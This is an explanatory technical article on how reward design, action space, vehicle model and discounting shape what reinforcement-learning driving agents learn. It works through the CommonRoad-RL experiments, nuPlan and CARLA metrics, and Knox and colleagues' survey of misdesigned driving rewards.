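# How reward, action space and vehicle model shape what a reinforcement-learning driving agent learns

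## A driving task written as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. In autonomous driving, researchers apply it mainly to motion planning, which decides where the car goes next. The planner crashes often before it drives well, so researchers train it almost entirely in simulation.

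The designers of the simulation decide which outcomes earn points, which commands the program may give, and which equations turn a command into motion. These choices vary between research groups. In *CommonRoad-RL*, which presents a software toolbox for training driving agents, Wang, Krasowski and Althoff observed that researchers typically tailor the environment to their own question and rarely compare variants, because building several takes too much time. Two published crash rates can therefore differ because one agent drives better or because the groups defined different tasks. Telling these cases apart requires a common way to write down the task, and the field uses the Markov decision process (MDP).

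### The parts of the process

A car is travelling on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 900 m before its exit. A lorry is 60 m ahead in the same lane, travelling at 22.5 m/s. The car can slow down, follow the lorry and reach the exit after about 40 s. It can also pass the lorry, return to the right-hand lane and reach the exit after 30 s. Passing takes roughly 16 s and nearly 500 m of road, so the car has room to do it before the exit, though another car in the left lane could block the manoeuvre.

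Wang and colleagues write the MDP as five items, (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states, each a complete description of one moment: the position, speed and heading of the car, the lorry and every other road user, together with the road. "Markov" means the state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. A is the action space, the set of commands available at each step, for example a steering angle and an acceleration. P is the transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. The reward function r assigns a number to each transition. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

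The agent usually receives an observation, which contains less information than the full state. In CommonRoad-RL, the observation can include the car's own speed, its offset from the lane centre, the distance to the goal, the time remaining, and the gap and relative speed to up to six surrounding vehicles. It doesn't include other drivers' intentions, such as whether a lorry driver is about to pull out. Aradi (2020), in *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that these unknown intentions make the problem a partially observable MDP, although simpler studies assume that the agent has all the information it needs.

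A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, given an observation. An episode is one run of the task. It ends when the car reaches the goal, time runs out, or something happens that makes the task impossible or counts as an unacceptable mistake, usually a collision or leaving the road. Some designers end the episode earlier, for instance when the car comes too close to another vehicle. Aradi reports that this speeds up training but must be designed carefully.

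The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given step onwards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Comfort, courtesy and traffic law influence that policy only if they change the rewards that make up the return.

Most of the experiments on driving agents search for a policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) calls it the dominant algorithm among those that learn without an explicit model of the environment. In each round, the current policy drives for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the simulator at once. A learned value function predicts the return from each state, and the algorithm computes an advantage A for each action taken, which measures how much better the outcome was than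 predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Repeated adjustments on the same batch of data can wreck a working policy, so PPO tracks the ratio ρ between the new and old probability of each action and maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy changed lanes in some situation with probability 0.10. If the lane change went well, the objective rewards raising that probability to 0.12 but no further until the next round, when the updated policy collects fresh data. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

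### Where the designers' choices enter

The reward determines how arriving late compares with arriving early, and how either compares with a crash. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, found that rewards for lane changing and overtaking are fairly similar across studies: they penalise collisions or short distances to other vehicles, reward speed or progress, and often include a penalty for harsh acceleration and a term for obeying the rules. The weights vary more. When a designer adds these terms together, the weights set how much extra collision risk a second saved is worth, whether or not the designer intended that trade-off.

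The action space limits what the agent can try. If the only commands are to accelerate and to brake, the agent cannot learn to pass the lorry, whatever the reward. Aradi distinguishes direct control (steering, throttle, brake) from behavioural commands such as "change lane", which a conventional controller carries out. Li and colleagues describe a middle level, where the policy picks a trajectory or a target point. Behavioural commands make the task shorter and easier to explore, but the controller then determines the shape of the swerve around the lorry, so the agent does not learn it.

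The vehicle model is part of the transition rule P, but it is easy to overlook because many papers describe it in only a line or two. A point-mass model treats the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction within a friction limit, so it can move sideways into a gap without turning first. A kinematic bicycle model, with one front and one rear wheel that roll without slipping, has to steer to get there. The same commands, or their nearest equivalents, therefore lead to different next states in the two models. More detailed models take more computing time at every step of a long training run, so researchers in this field mostly use simple ones, as Aradi finds.

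P also covers the other road users, so the lorry's movement is part of how the state changes. Many simulators move such vehicles along tracks recorded from real drivers. Others use a rule, most often the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a vehicle's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead. If our car pulls out in front of someone in the left lane, an IDM driver brakes, whereas a replayed driver continues as recorded and may run into the back of our car.

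### Three effects of a modelling choice

A change to the reward, the action space or the transition rule can change which policy is best. Suppose reaching the exit earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, with no discounting, and that following the lorry never leads to a crash but passing it does once in a hundred attempts. (These numbers are invented, and real risks are much lower.) Following then has an expected return of 100 and passing one of 98, so the best policy is to follow. If the reward also deducts one point for each second on the road, and following takes 40 seconds while passing takes about 30, the expected returns fall to 60 and about 68. The best policy is then to pass, which leads to a crash in 1% of episodes even though the crash penalty is unchanged.

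A design choice can also affect whether training finds the best policy without changing which policy is best. PPO learns from what its own policy has tried. If only arrivals and crashes are rewarded or penalised, an untrained policy that steers more or less at random may repeatedly leave the road within seconds, and a batch of data without any arrivals contains no information about how to arrive. A designer might therefore add 0.1 points for each metre by which the car gets closer to the exit. Without discounting, these rewards add up to 90 points for every episode that ends at the exit, however long it takes, so they do not favour one way of arriving over another. Following the lorry remains slightly better than passing it, as in the version without a time penalty, but now every step gives some feedback. The dense reward in CommonRoad-RL has a term of this form. Whether such a term helps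 in practice has to be tested, partly because discounting makes the total differ between arrivals and partly because such terms are usually combined with others.

Finally, a choice can change what the test measures, even without retraining the policy. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) scored four planners on their nuPlan benchmark, first against replayed traffic and then with the other vehicles under IDM control. With IDM traffic, the score of a planner that only drives straight ahead rose from 0.32 to 0.37, and that of a rule-based planner that itself uses IDM rose from 0.73 to 0.76. The scores of two planners trained to imitate human drivers each fell by 0.01. These shifts are small but come entirely from the traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage because the vehicles around it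 follow a similar rule.

In practice, the effects often occur together because a group that replaces the point-mass model with a bicycle model usually does so for both training and testing. If the collision rate then rises, the best available policy may have become worse, training may not have reached it, or the simulated car may be harder to move out of the way. One collision rate per model is not enough to distinguish these explanations. That requires further tests, such as cross-evaluation, which runs each trained policy under the other model.

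### Discounting and the length of a time step

The meaning of the discount factor γ depends on how long a step lasts. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is commonly called the effective horizon because rewards much further away have little weight. For γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps. That is 10 s at 0.1 s per step, but 4 s at 0.04 s per step, the interval in the German motorway data that Wang and colleagues use. To keep a 10 s horizon with the shorter step, γ would have to be 0.996.

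This is enough to reverse the decision about the lorry. In this version, arrival still earns 100 points, a crash still loses 100 and passing still carries a 1% crash risk, but there is no time penalty and any crash happens 10 s into the manoeuvre. With γ = 0.99, the expected returns are as follows.

| Time step | Effective horizon | Expected return, passing | Expected return, following |
|---|---|---|---|
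| 0.04 s | 4 s | −0.028 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 s | 10 s | 4.49 | 1.80 |

At the longer step, passing is the better choice because arriving 10 s sooner makes the discounted reward at the exit almost three times as large. At the shorter step, the exit is so many steps away that its 100 points shrink to about 0.05, and the possible crash outweighs them because it is nearer in time. The returns in that row are also tiny, so they give a learning algorithm only a weak signal. Two papers can therefore use the same reward and γ while their agents face different problems, and readers need both γ and the time step to check. The CommonRoad-RL paper states the time step but gives γ only as a number between 0 and 1, and refers readers to its published configuration files for the settings.

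### Test beds and metrics

CommonRoad, a collection of motion-planning benchmarks from the Technical University of Munich, was created to address this difficulty. Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger argued in *CommonRoad* that describing an experiment precisely enough to reproduce it might take several pages, so authors publish only the key aspects and nobody can repeat the work. A CommonRoad benchmark combines a scenario, a vehicle model, the vehicle's parameters and a cost function under one identifier. CommonRoad-RL adds an interface for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues cut drone recordings of German motorways into 3000 scenarios of 40 s, removed one vehicle from each and gave the agent that vehicle's starting point and destination. They reported a goal-reaching rate, a collision rate and an off-road rate, each the share of episodes that ended that way. Because these rates are per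 episode, they depend on how long and how busy the episodes are.

Several simulators do something similar with city traffic that the robotaxi company Waymo recorded and released. They load a recorded scene and let the learned policy control one or more of the vehicles in it, and the same kinds of rates apply.

CARLA is an open-source simulator with three-dimensional towns, weather, cameras and other sensors, and a physics engine that includes wheel friction and suspension. Its public leaderboard reports route completion, which is the percentage of the planned route that the car covers, and a driving score, which is route completion multiplied by an infraction penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* names the driving score as the main metric. A car that completes 80% of a route with an infraction penalty of 0.5 scores 40.

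An earlier version of the penalty formula was exponential, and the organisers of the CARLA leaderboard found that participants could raise their score by stopping early. Suppose a policy commits one infraction in every tenth of the route and each one multiplies the score by 0.8. Driving the whole route earns 100 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 points, whereas parking at the halfway mark earns 50 × 0.8⁵, or about 16. The organisers switched to a linear penalty, so driving scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

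nuPlan rests on 1282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its planners output a trajectory, and a controller then moves the simulated car along it using a kinematic bicycle model. The benchmark can run open-loop, where it compares the planned path with what the human driver did, or closed-loop, where the planner's own actions determine what it meets next. The difference is large. In the baseline results of Karnchanachari and colleagues, an imitation-trained planner called UrbanDriver beat the IDM planner by 0.90 to 0.30 in open loop, and lost to it by 0.68 to 0.73 in closed loop with replayed traffic. For a policy that has to live with the consequences of its own driving, only the closed-loop result is of much use.

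The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 1. It is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2), multiplied by several penalty factors. Leaving the drivable area or failing to make progress sets the scenario's score to zero, and an at-fault collision or driving against the traffic either halves it or sets it to zero. A planner that does everything else perfectly but earns only half the marks for progress still gets 13.5/16, or 0.84. A car that drives slowly behind the lorry therefore loses fairly little, as long as it keeps moving.

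## An experiment that changes one component at a time

In 2021, Wang and colleagues used CommonRoad-RL to vary the reward, the action space and the vehicle model one at a time. The experiment is small and served mainly to demonstrate the software, but it is a useful starting point because all of its agents drive on the same roads in the same traffic and learn with the same algorithm.

### Four agents on the same motorway

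The 3000 motorway scenarios come from highD, a dataset with 16.5 hours of vehicle trajectories. Each scenario lasts 1000 steps of 0.04 s. The agent replaces a randomly chosen vehicle, and the other vehicles follow their recorded movements.

Wang and colleagues trained four agents with PPO. One is the baseline, and each of the others differs from it in one setting.

| Agent | Reward | Commands | Vehicle model |
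|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Sparse | Continuous | Point-mass |
| Dense-reward agent | Dense | Continuous | Point-mass |
| Discrete agent | Sparse | Discrete | Point-mass |
| Bicycle agent | Sparse | Continuous | Kinematic bicycle |

The toolbox has about 60 adjustable parameters. Wang and colleagues kept the default observations and reward coefficients throughout. A million training steps, or about 11 hours of driving, took roughly 33 minutes on 32 processor threads.

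Changing one setting at a time required four agents, rather than the eight needed to cover every combination, but it cannot reveal how the settings interact. For instance, no agent combined the dense reward with the bicycle model, so the experiment could not show whether frequent feedback helps more when the car is harder to steer.

### The sparse reward did better

The sparse reward gives 50 points for reaching the destination. It deducts 50 for a collision, 20 for leaving the road and 10 for running out of time, and these amounts also determine how much crash risk the agent will accept in order to arrive. All other steps earn nothing. The dense reward keeps these payments and adds three terms at every step. With the coefficients from the paper's appendix, they read:

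- progress: 0.5 × [d_long(k − 1) − d_long(k)] + 0.5 × [d_lat(k − 1) − d_lat(k)]
- safe distance: −exp(5 × d_lead / d_safe), but only when the car is closer than the safe distance
- lane centre: 1 × |d_offset|

Here k is the step number, d_long and d_lat are the distances to the goal along and across the road, d_lead is the gap to the vehicle ahead, d_safe is the gap that counts as safe, and d_offset is the distance from the lane centre. All distances are in metres.

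The sparse-reward agent reached its goal clearly more often than the dense-reward agent. It collided and left the road less often, but ran out of time slightly more often. Wang and colleagues did not compare total rewards because the two reward functions have different scales. They call the differences in these rates significant but report no statistical test, and they show each agent's rates only as curves.

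The only numerical result in their text is a range of goal-reaching rates, from 40% to 85%. They don't say which agents had the lowest and highest rates. The 40% probably belongs to the dense-reward agent, because they describe the other three as similar to each other or only moderately different.

This result is unexpected because a dense reward is supposed to make learning easier. It may be partly because the motorway task suits a sparse reward. The agent starts at a human driver's speed and heading, and its goal is a place that this driver reached within 40 s, so even a poor policy will sometimes reach it.

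The ranking from the motorway experiment was reversed on another road in the same toolbox. In *Training RL Agent with no obstacle*, a thread on the CommonRoad forum, a user described training a point-mass agent with the sparse reward and discrete commands on a stretch of racing track without other vehicles. After about 500,000 steps, the agent had not reached the goal in any episode. Wang replied that the agent could solve this scenario only with the "hybrid" reward, because the goal was too far away to reach by chance. In the later software, the "hybrid" reward includes the terms of the paper's dense reward.

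Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation for the motorway result. They suspect that the dense reward is more sensitive to its coefficients and that the default values were not good enough for the agent to learn good behaviour. They recommend an automatic search for better values, which the toolbox supports, but they report no results from one. Their experiment therefore compares a simple reward with one untuned version of the dense reward.

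### The signs in the printed formula

Wang and colleagues also write that they chose an exponential function for the dense reward to severely penalise driving too close. With the printed coefficient of +5, however, the penalty is largest at the edge of the safe distance and shrinks as the car moves closer. A coefficient of −5 would make the penalty grow as the car moves closer, as intended. The table gives the penalty for a single step.

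| Gap to the vehicle ahead | Coefficient +5, as printed | Coefficient −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Just inside the safe distance | −148 | −0.007 |
| Half the safe distance | −12 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of the safe distance | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Contact | −1 | −1 |

Under the printed formula, the penalty for one step just inside the safe distance is about three times the 50-point penalty for a collision. An agent in that position can drop back, but it incurs a large penalty at each step it needs to do so. It can also reduce the penalty by moving closer to the vehicle ahead, at the risk of the smaller collision penalty. The agent faces this choice from the start of the episode if the human driver it replaces was already too close.

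The lane-centre term also appears to have the wrong sign. As printed, it rewards the agent for being away from the middle of the lane. A car that is 1 m off-centre gets one point per step, or 25 points per second, while driving towards the goal at 30 m/s gives 15 points per second. In two seconds, the off-centre car gets as many points as it would for reaching the goal.

Reversing the sign removes this incentive, but the term remains very large. If the car takes 4 s to change lanes and the lanes are 3.5 m wide, its average distance from the nearest lane centre is just under 0.9 m. The penalty for the manoeuvre is then about 88 points, compared with 50 for a collision. Passing a lorry takes two lane changes, so the penalty is about 175. The progress term does little to offset this because it rewards distance, not speed. An agent trained this way has a strong incentive to stay behind the lorry,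 even if it risks running out of time, since the penalty for that is only 10 points.

Discounting gives even more relative weight to the terms that apply at every step. The PPO settings in the toolbox's repository, which the forum user with the racing track had copied, include γ = 0.99. If the agents of 2021 used the same value, their effective horizon was 4 s, and a 50-point reward for arriving 10 s later counted for only about 4 points. This is a weak signal for the sparse-reward agent, but no other reward competes with it as long as the car stays on the road and avoids collisions. The dense-reward agent, however, can gain or lose up to 100 points by driving 1 m from the lane centre for four seconds.

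The printed text does not show which signs the reward terms had when the agent was trained. In the CommonRoad forum thread *How to change the reward function*, Kevin asked why new reward values made no difference to training. Wang answered that the code already contains the signs of all reward terms and that users need to set only the size of the coefficients. If so, the appendix could list a positive 5 while the software applied the penalty correctly. The configuration posted in the racing-track thread, however, contains a safe-distance coefficient of −1, which would give the printed formula the right direction, and a lane-centre coefficient of 0. Both pieces of evidence suggest a slip in the printed version, but they concern later use of the software.

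The paper's formula for the discrete commands contains a similar slip, an index that runs one step too far. As written, the formula gives a fourth value at twice the stated maximum, although Wang and colleagues count only three values per direction. Misprints in the dense reward would therefore not be surprising.

The driving results don't resolve the question either. The reward-comparison plots show collision rates below 20% and time-outs below 8%. If the dense-reward agent did reach its goal in only 40% of episodes, it must have left the road in at least about a third of them. Either a reward for moving away from the lane centre or a correctly signed reward with badly balanced coefficients could produce this behaviour.

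### Discrete commands were slower to learn

In the baseline, the policy can choose any acceleration along and across the road, up to the limits of the vehicle model. The discrete agent instead chooses the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. At every step, it picks one of three values (−10, 0 or 10 m/s³) for each direction, which makes nine combinations.

The discrete agent learned more slowly than the baseline, but after 1.5 million training steps its total reward and its goal-reaching, collision and off-road rates were similar. Wang and colleagues think the delay most likely arose because the agent had fewer actions with which to find good behaviour.

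That may be right, but the experiment changed two things at once. The discrete agent has fewer options, and it controls acceleration indirectly, by choosing jerk. The baseline can go from coasting to hard braking in one step, while the discrete agent can change its acceleration by only 0.4 m/s² per step and has to start braking earlier. It also has to take its current acceleration into account, because a jerk of zero leaves that acceleration unchanged. Testing an agent with nine fixed accelerations, or one with a continuous choice of jerk, would have separated the effects of the two changes.

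The length of training also matters. If Wang and colleagues had stopped while the discrete agent was still catching up, they would have found a difference between the action spaces that later disappeared. The axis for the reward comparison is marked only up to 750,000 steps, half the length of the action comparison. The dense-reward agent may have been stuck by then or may have needed more time.

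### The point-mass agent had an easier car

The point-mass agent did moderately better than the bicycle agent. It collected more reward, reached its goal more often and had fewer collisions, while the off-road rates were almost identical. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the point mass's ability to move sideways without steering, which makes it easier to avoid other vehicles and reach its goal. They concede that some of its solutions might not be drivable.

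This concession affects what the collision rates mean, because each agent was scored on the vehicle model it had trained with. A sideways jump that no real car could make therefore counts as an avoided collision. Testing each agent on the other's vehicle model would help show whether the point-mass agent made better decisions or just had a more agile car. This would require translating between their commands, because the point-mass model takes accelerations in two directions and the bicycle model takes an acceleration and a steering rate.

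The bicycle model steers more realistically than the point-mass model, but the code enforces a friction limit only for the point-mass model. According to Wang's reply in *Training RL Agent with no obstacle*, the only agent that succeeded on the racing track used the bicycle model with continuous commands, and point-mass agents never got round the first bend. Wang suspected that the bend was too sharp for the friction limit. If so, the bicycle agent succeeded because it could corner with more grip than the tyres would provide, and its solution might not be drivable either.

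On a motorway, where bends are gentle, the friction limit probably matters less and the freedom to move sideways matters more. This would explain why the point mass did better on highD but failed on the track. It also means that neither result shows which model makes the task easier in general.

In the forum post *No velocity restriction for ego vehicle?*, Annabel reported that a point-mass agent with the parameters of a BMW 320i drove faster than the listed maximum of 50.8 m/s (183 km/h). Someone replied that the software sets the acceleration to zero above the maximum, and asked whether the speed then stayed constant. The 2021 experiments used the same car parameters, but it is unknown whether any of their agents drove that fast. An agent that can exceed its car's top speed could use the extra speed to reach its goal on time.

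### Did the reward matter most?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward definition affected performance more than the action space or the vehicle model did. This fairly describes these four agents, but it is much weaker as a general ranking, because the size of each effect depends on how large a change the designers made. Moving from a sparse reward to an untuned dense one is a big change, whereas replacing continuous commands with nine combinations of jerk still lets the agent steer, brake and accelerate freely. If the discrete agent had only been able to speed up or slow down, the action space might have had the largest effect.

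Chance may also explain some of the differences. Training runs that differ only in their seed can end with different policies, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many seeds they used. The gap between the rewards, if it is anywhere near 40% against 85%, is probably too large to come from chance alone, but chance could more easily explain the moderate gap between the vehicle models. They could have repeated the training to check, since at the speed they report, ten runs of a million steps for each of the four agents would take about 22 hours, and ten runs for each of the eight combinations about 44 hours.

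They also don't describe a separate set of test scenarios. The published rates come from curves recorded during training, so they show how well the agents learned these motorway scenes but little about how the agents would do on new ones.

The ranking of rewards also calls for caution because the learning algorithm's settings can influence which reward looks better. *CaRL* (2025) reports training on 300 million samples in CARLA, at least 200 times as many as in the 2021 comparisons, and finds that complex rewards led PPO to degenerate policies when each update used a large batch of data. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) still uses the method of changing one component at a time, comparing two networks of identical architecture that were trained with PPO and differed only in their reward.

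### What others have done with the toolbox

CommonRoad-RL was meant to make such comparisons routine. The released package includes tools for optimising reward coefficients and analysing a trained model's sensitivity. Wang and colleagues also offer the paper's models for download, along with a second set trained with the same configurations on a later version of the code. Anyone repeating the three comparisons could start from these models.

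Users would have to check the reward settings carefully. The example on Wang and colleagues' toolbox page deducts 100 points for a collision and 50 for leaving the road, while the paper deducts 50 and 20. The reward names also differ. In the configuration from the racing-track thread, the "dense" reward has only two coefficients, one for the distance to the goal and one for the distance to obstacles, and the terms of the paper's dense reward appear under "hybrid". A user who selects "dense" in that version will not reproduce the 2021 dense-reward agent.

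Other groups have used the toolbox mainly as a source of realistic motorway tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built from highD with the observations of CommonRoad-RL. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer from an expert's behaviour the limits that the expert respected. One version of the benchmark limits the car to 40 m/s, and another requires it to keep at least 20 m from other vehicles. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports results for several learning methods on the same two tasks, averaged over ten seeds. Averaging makes the comparison of methods more reliable than single runs would, but neither study was designed to compare rewards, commands or vehicle models.

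## What a reward function says about crashing, waiting and arriving

The crash rates of Wang and colleagues' agents depended on which behaviour the reward favoured and on how well PPO learned that behaviour. Researchers can examine the reward before training anything. Every possible drive has a return, so a reward function ranks all drives from best to worst. If a drive that ends in a crash ranks above one that ends safely, a perfect learning algorithm will choose the crash over the safe drive, and better training will make an imperfect one more likely to do the same.

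### Nineteen published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined published rewards in this way in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. They collected 19 papers from 2017 to 2020, including all the papers on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues on autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked ten to study closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so they wrote to the authors.

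For each reward, they then estimated the return when the car arrives, when it drives well until it crashes halfway, and when it never leaves its parking place. Where a paper gave no route length, they usually assumed 1 km. They added up the rewards without discounting, which researchers generally consider correct for tasks that end, although nearly all of the papers describe training with discounting. They excluded one paper because collisions seemed impossible in its task, which left nine.

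The three drives serve two of the eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. The table lists all eight.

| Check | Example from driving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian | 13 of 19 papers pay for style, 2 more arguably do; none of the 8 studied closely gives a guarantee |
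| Wrong preference order | Crashing halfway earns more than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Excessive risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking even when crashes are frequent | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The car circles to collect progress points | No catastrophic case, one milder one |
| Missing outcomes | Harsh braking costs nothing because the reward ignores comfort | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant terms | Separate penalties for collisions and repairs count the same damage twice | No count |
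| Trial and error | The designer adjusts the weights until the agent drives well | 8 of the 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the time step | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first five checks as a fault in the reward and a failure on the last three as a warning. Their 2021 version still listed the check for missing outcomes among the warnings. This check is highly subjective, as they acknowledge, because nobody has agreed on a complete list of what a driving reward should measure. Their own list includes progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car.

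The milder loophole comes from an agent for a racing video game. Its reward fell as the car moved away from the middle of the track, so the agent stayed in the middle and missed the best racing line. Its designers reported this in their paper.

The preference check needs the least judgement, since almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it into a certain collision. One of the rewards that failed it came from a paper on driving through a roundabout in CARLA. That reward gave 601.5 points for crashing halfway and −50 for standing still until the time limit. The car gained about 49 points per second at 5 m/s, the speed with the highest reward, and lost 11 for a collision in which it also left its lane, so less than a quarter of a second at that speed offset the penalty.

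The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA was one point per metre. By Knox and colleagues' reconstruction, it deducted 0.00002 points for complete collision damage, which the car could earn back by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. It deducted 2 points for leaving the lane entirely. One of the seven failures matters less than the others because it comes from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

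Some of the other checks are much harder. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating rewards, but calls it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a task as complex as driving. Comparing three drives can reveal a serious fault, but a reward that passes may still have a loophole in some unusual traffic situation.

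### The indifference point

Two of the nine rewards ranked the three drives correctly, with arriving first, parking second and crashing last. For these, Knox and colleagues asked how likely a crash must be before parking becomes the better choice. If p is the probability of a crash and G is the return, the expected return of driving is

(1 − p) × G(arrive) + p × G(crash).

Setting this equal to G(park) and solving for p gives the indifference point:

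p* = [G(arrive) − G(park)] / [G(arrive) − G(crash)]

At a crash risk below p*, driving has the higher expected return. Above it, parking does. (Knox and colleagues use p for the probability of success, which leads to the same result.)

One of the two rewards comes from a study of turning at intersections. It gives 1 point for arriving and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each step of 0.2 s. Knox and colleagues assume that the turn covers about 20 m and takes 4 s, or 20 steps. Arriving then returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and crashing halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that stands still until the 20 s limit loses 1 point. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than waiting as long as the probability of crashing is below (0.8 + 1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.165, which is about one turn in six. At that rate, the car completes roughly five turns and half of a sixth for each collision,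 a distance of about 0.11 km.

The other reward is from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed, and its indifference point is a crash risk of 3.8%, or 1.02 km per collision. The paper's appendix lists a crash return of −515.71, which omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty. The 1.02 km figure is based on the full penalty, which gives a crash return of about −2,342.

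Knox and colleagues estimated how far people in the United States drive per police-reported collision. Their most lenient benchmark is a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards, from LeTS-Drive, would favour driving with a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as this teenager. That ratio implies that the teenager drives about 2,000 km per collision. The estimate assumes that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would drive around 75,000 km per collision.

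The comparison is rough because LeTS-Drive moves through pedestrians at about walking pace, so a kilometre there contains far more chances of a collision than a kilometre on an average American road. The result also depends on what "parking" means. Knox and colleagues assume that the parked LeTS-Drive car sits in the simulator for 120 s and loses 0.1 points at every step, although the original training does not treat this time limit as the end of an episode. If parking earned zero instead, even a perfect drive, which scores −31, would be worse than parking. The same change to the intersection reward would lower its indifference point only from 16.5% to about 7%. The finding that seven rewards rank a crash above parking is therefore more robust than the exact distances for the other two.

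### Crashing or running out of time in CommonRoad-RL

Suppose a policy trained on the sparse reward of CommonRoad-RL (50 points for the goal, −50 for a collision, −10 for running out of time) either arrives or crashes. Its expected return without discounting is

50 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 50 − 100p.

The expected return exceeds −10, the return of a policy that never crashes and never arrives, whenever the crash probability p is below 0.6. A policy that crashes in 59% of episodes therefore ranks higher, with an expected return of −9. The two kinds of policy rank equally at p = 0.6, which corresponds to 1.4 km per collision if an episode covers 1.2 km (40 s at 30 m/s). A car can't safely stop on a motorway, so running out of time here means driving too cautiously, for instance staying behind a slow lorry.

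The trained agent won't necessarily crash in 59% of episodes. Because 50 − 100p rises as p falls, a policy that arrives just as often with fewer crashes always scores higher. The low crash penalty matters when driving more safely means arriving less often. For example, a more careful policy might turn one crash into an arrival but run out of time in two episodes where the car would otherwise have arrived. It would gain 100 points and lose 120, so the less careful policy would score higher.

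Discounting changes the threshold. Suppose γ = 0.99, each step lasts 0.04 s, and the car arrives after 30 s, crashes after 20 s or runs out of time after 40 s. The threshold then drops to about 8%, because the crash comes sooner and is discounted less than the goal. If the crash would instead happen just before the goal, the threshold is about 51%. The agent can therefore accept much more risk in a late manoeuvre than in an early one, even though the two crashes are equally bad for the people in the car.

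The obvious remedy is a larger crash penalty. With a penalty of C points, the undiscounted indifference point is 60/(50 + C).

| Crash penalty | Crash risk at indifference | Distance per collision, for 1.2 km episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 1.4 km |
| 500 | 11% | 10 km |
| 5,000 | 1.2% | 100 km |
| 100,000 | 0.06% | 2,000 km |

Matching even the drunk teenager would take a penalty 2,000 times the original. But suppose an agent midway through training crashes in 30% of episodes and arrives in the rest. With a penalty of 50, its expected return is 20, well above the −10 for running out of time. With a penalty of 5,000, the expected return falls to −1,465. An agent trained with PPO may then quickly learn to wait. Once it does, it rarely arrives and gets little experience that would teach it to drive well.

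Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that how bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the current policy drives, and that a penalty low enough for a beginner will be too low once the agent improves. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value. They didn't test either approach, and they leave showing that an agent can practically learn from such a reward to future work.

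Knox and colleagues also discuss where the true value might come from. One option is to express every outcome in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life to weigh small changes in the risk of death. Other outcomes are harder to price. A car that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest, but they would much rather use the second for their own commutes.

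### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved when a designer can add dense terms without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. Any addition that doesn't have this form will change the best policy for some combination of rewards and transition rules, though it may be harmless on a particular road. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that no other kind of shaping is safe without assumptions about the task.

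The proof that F is safe rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

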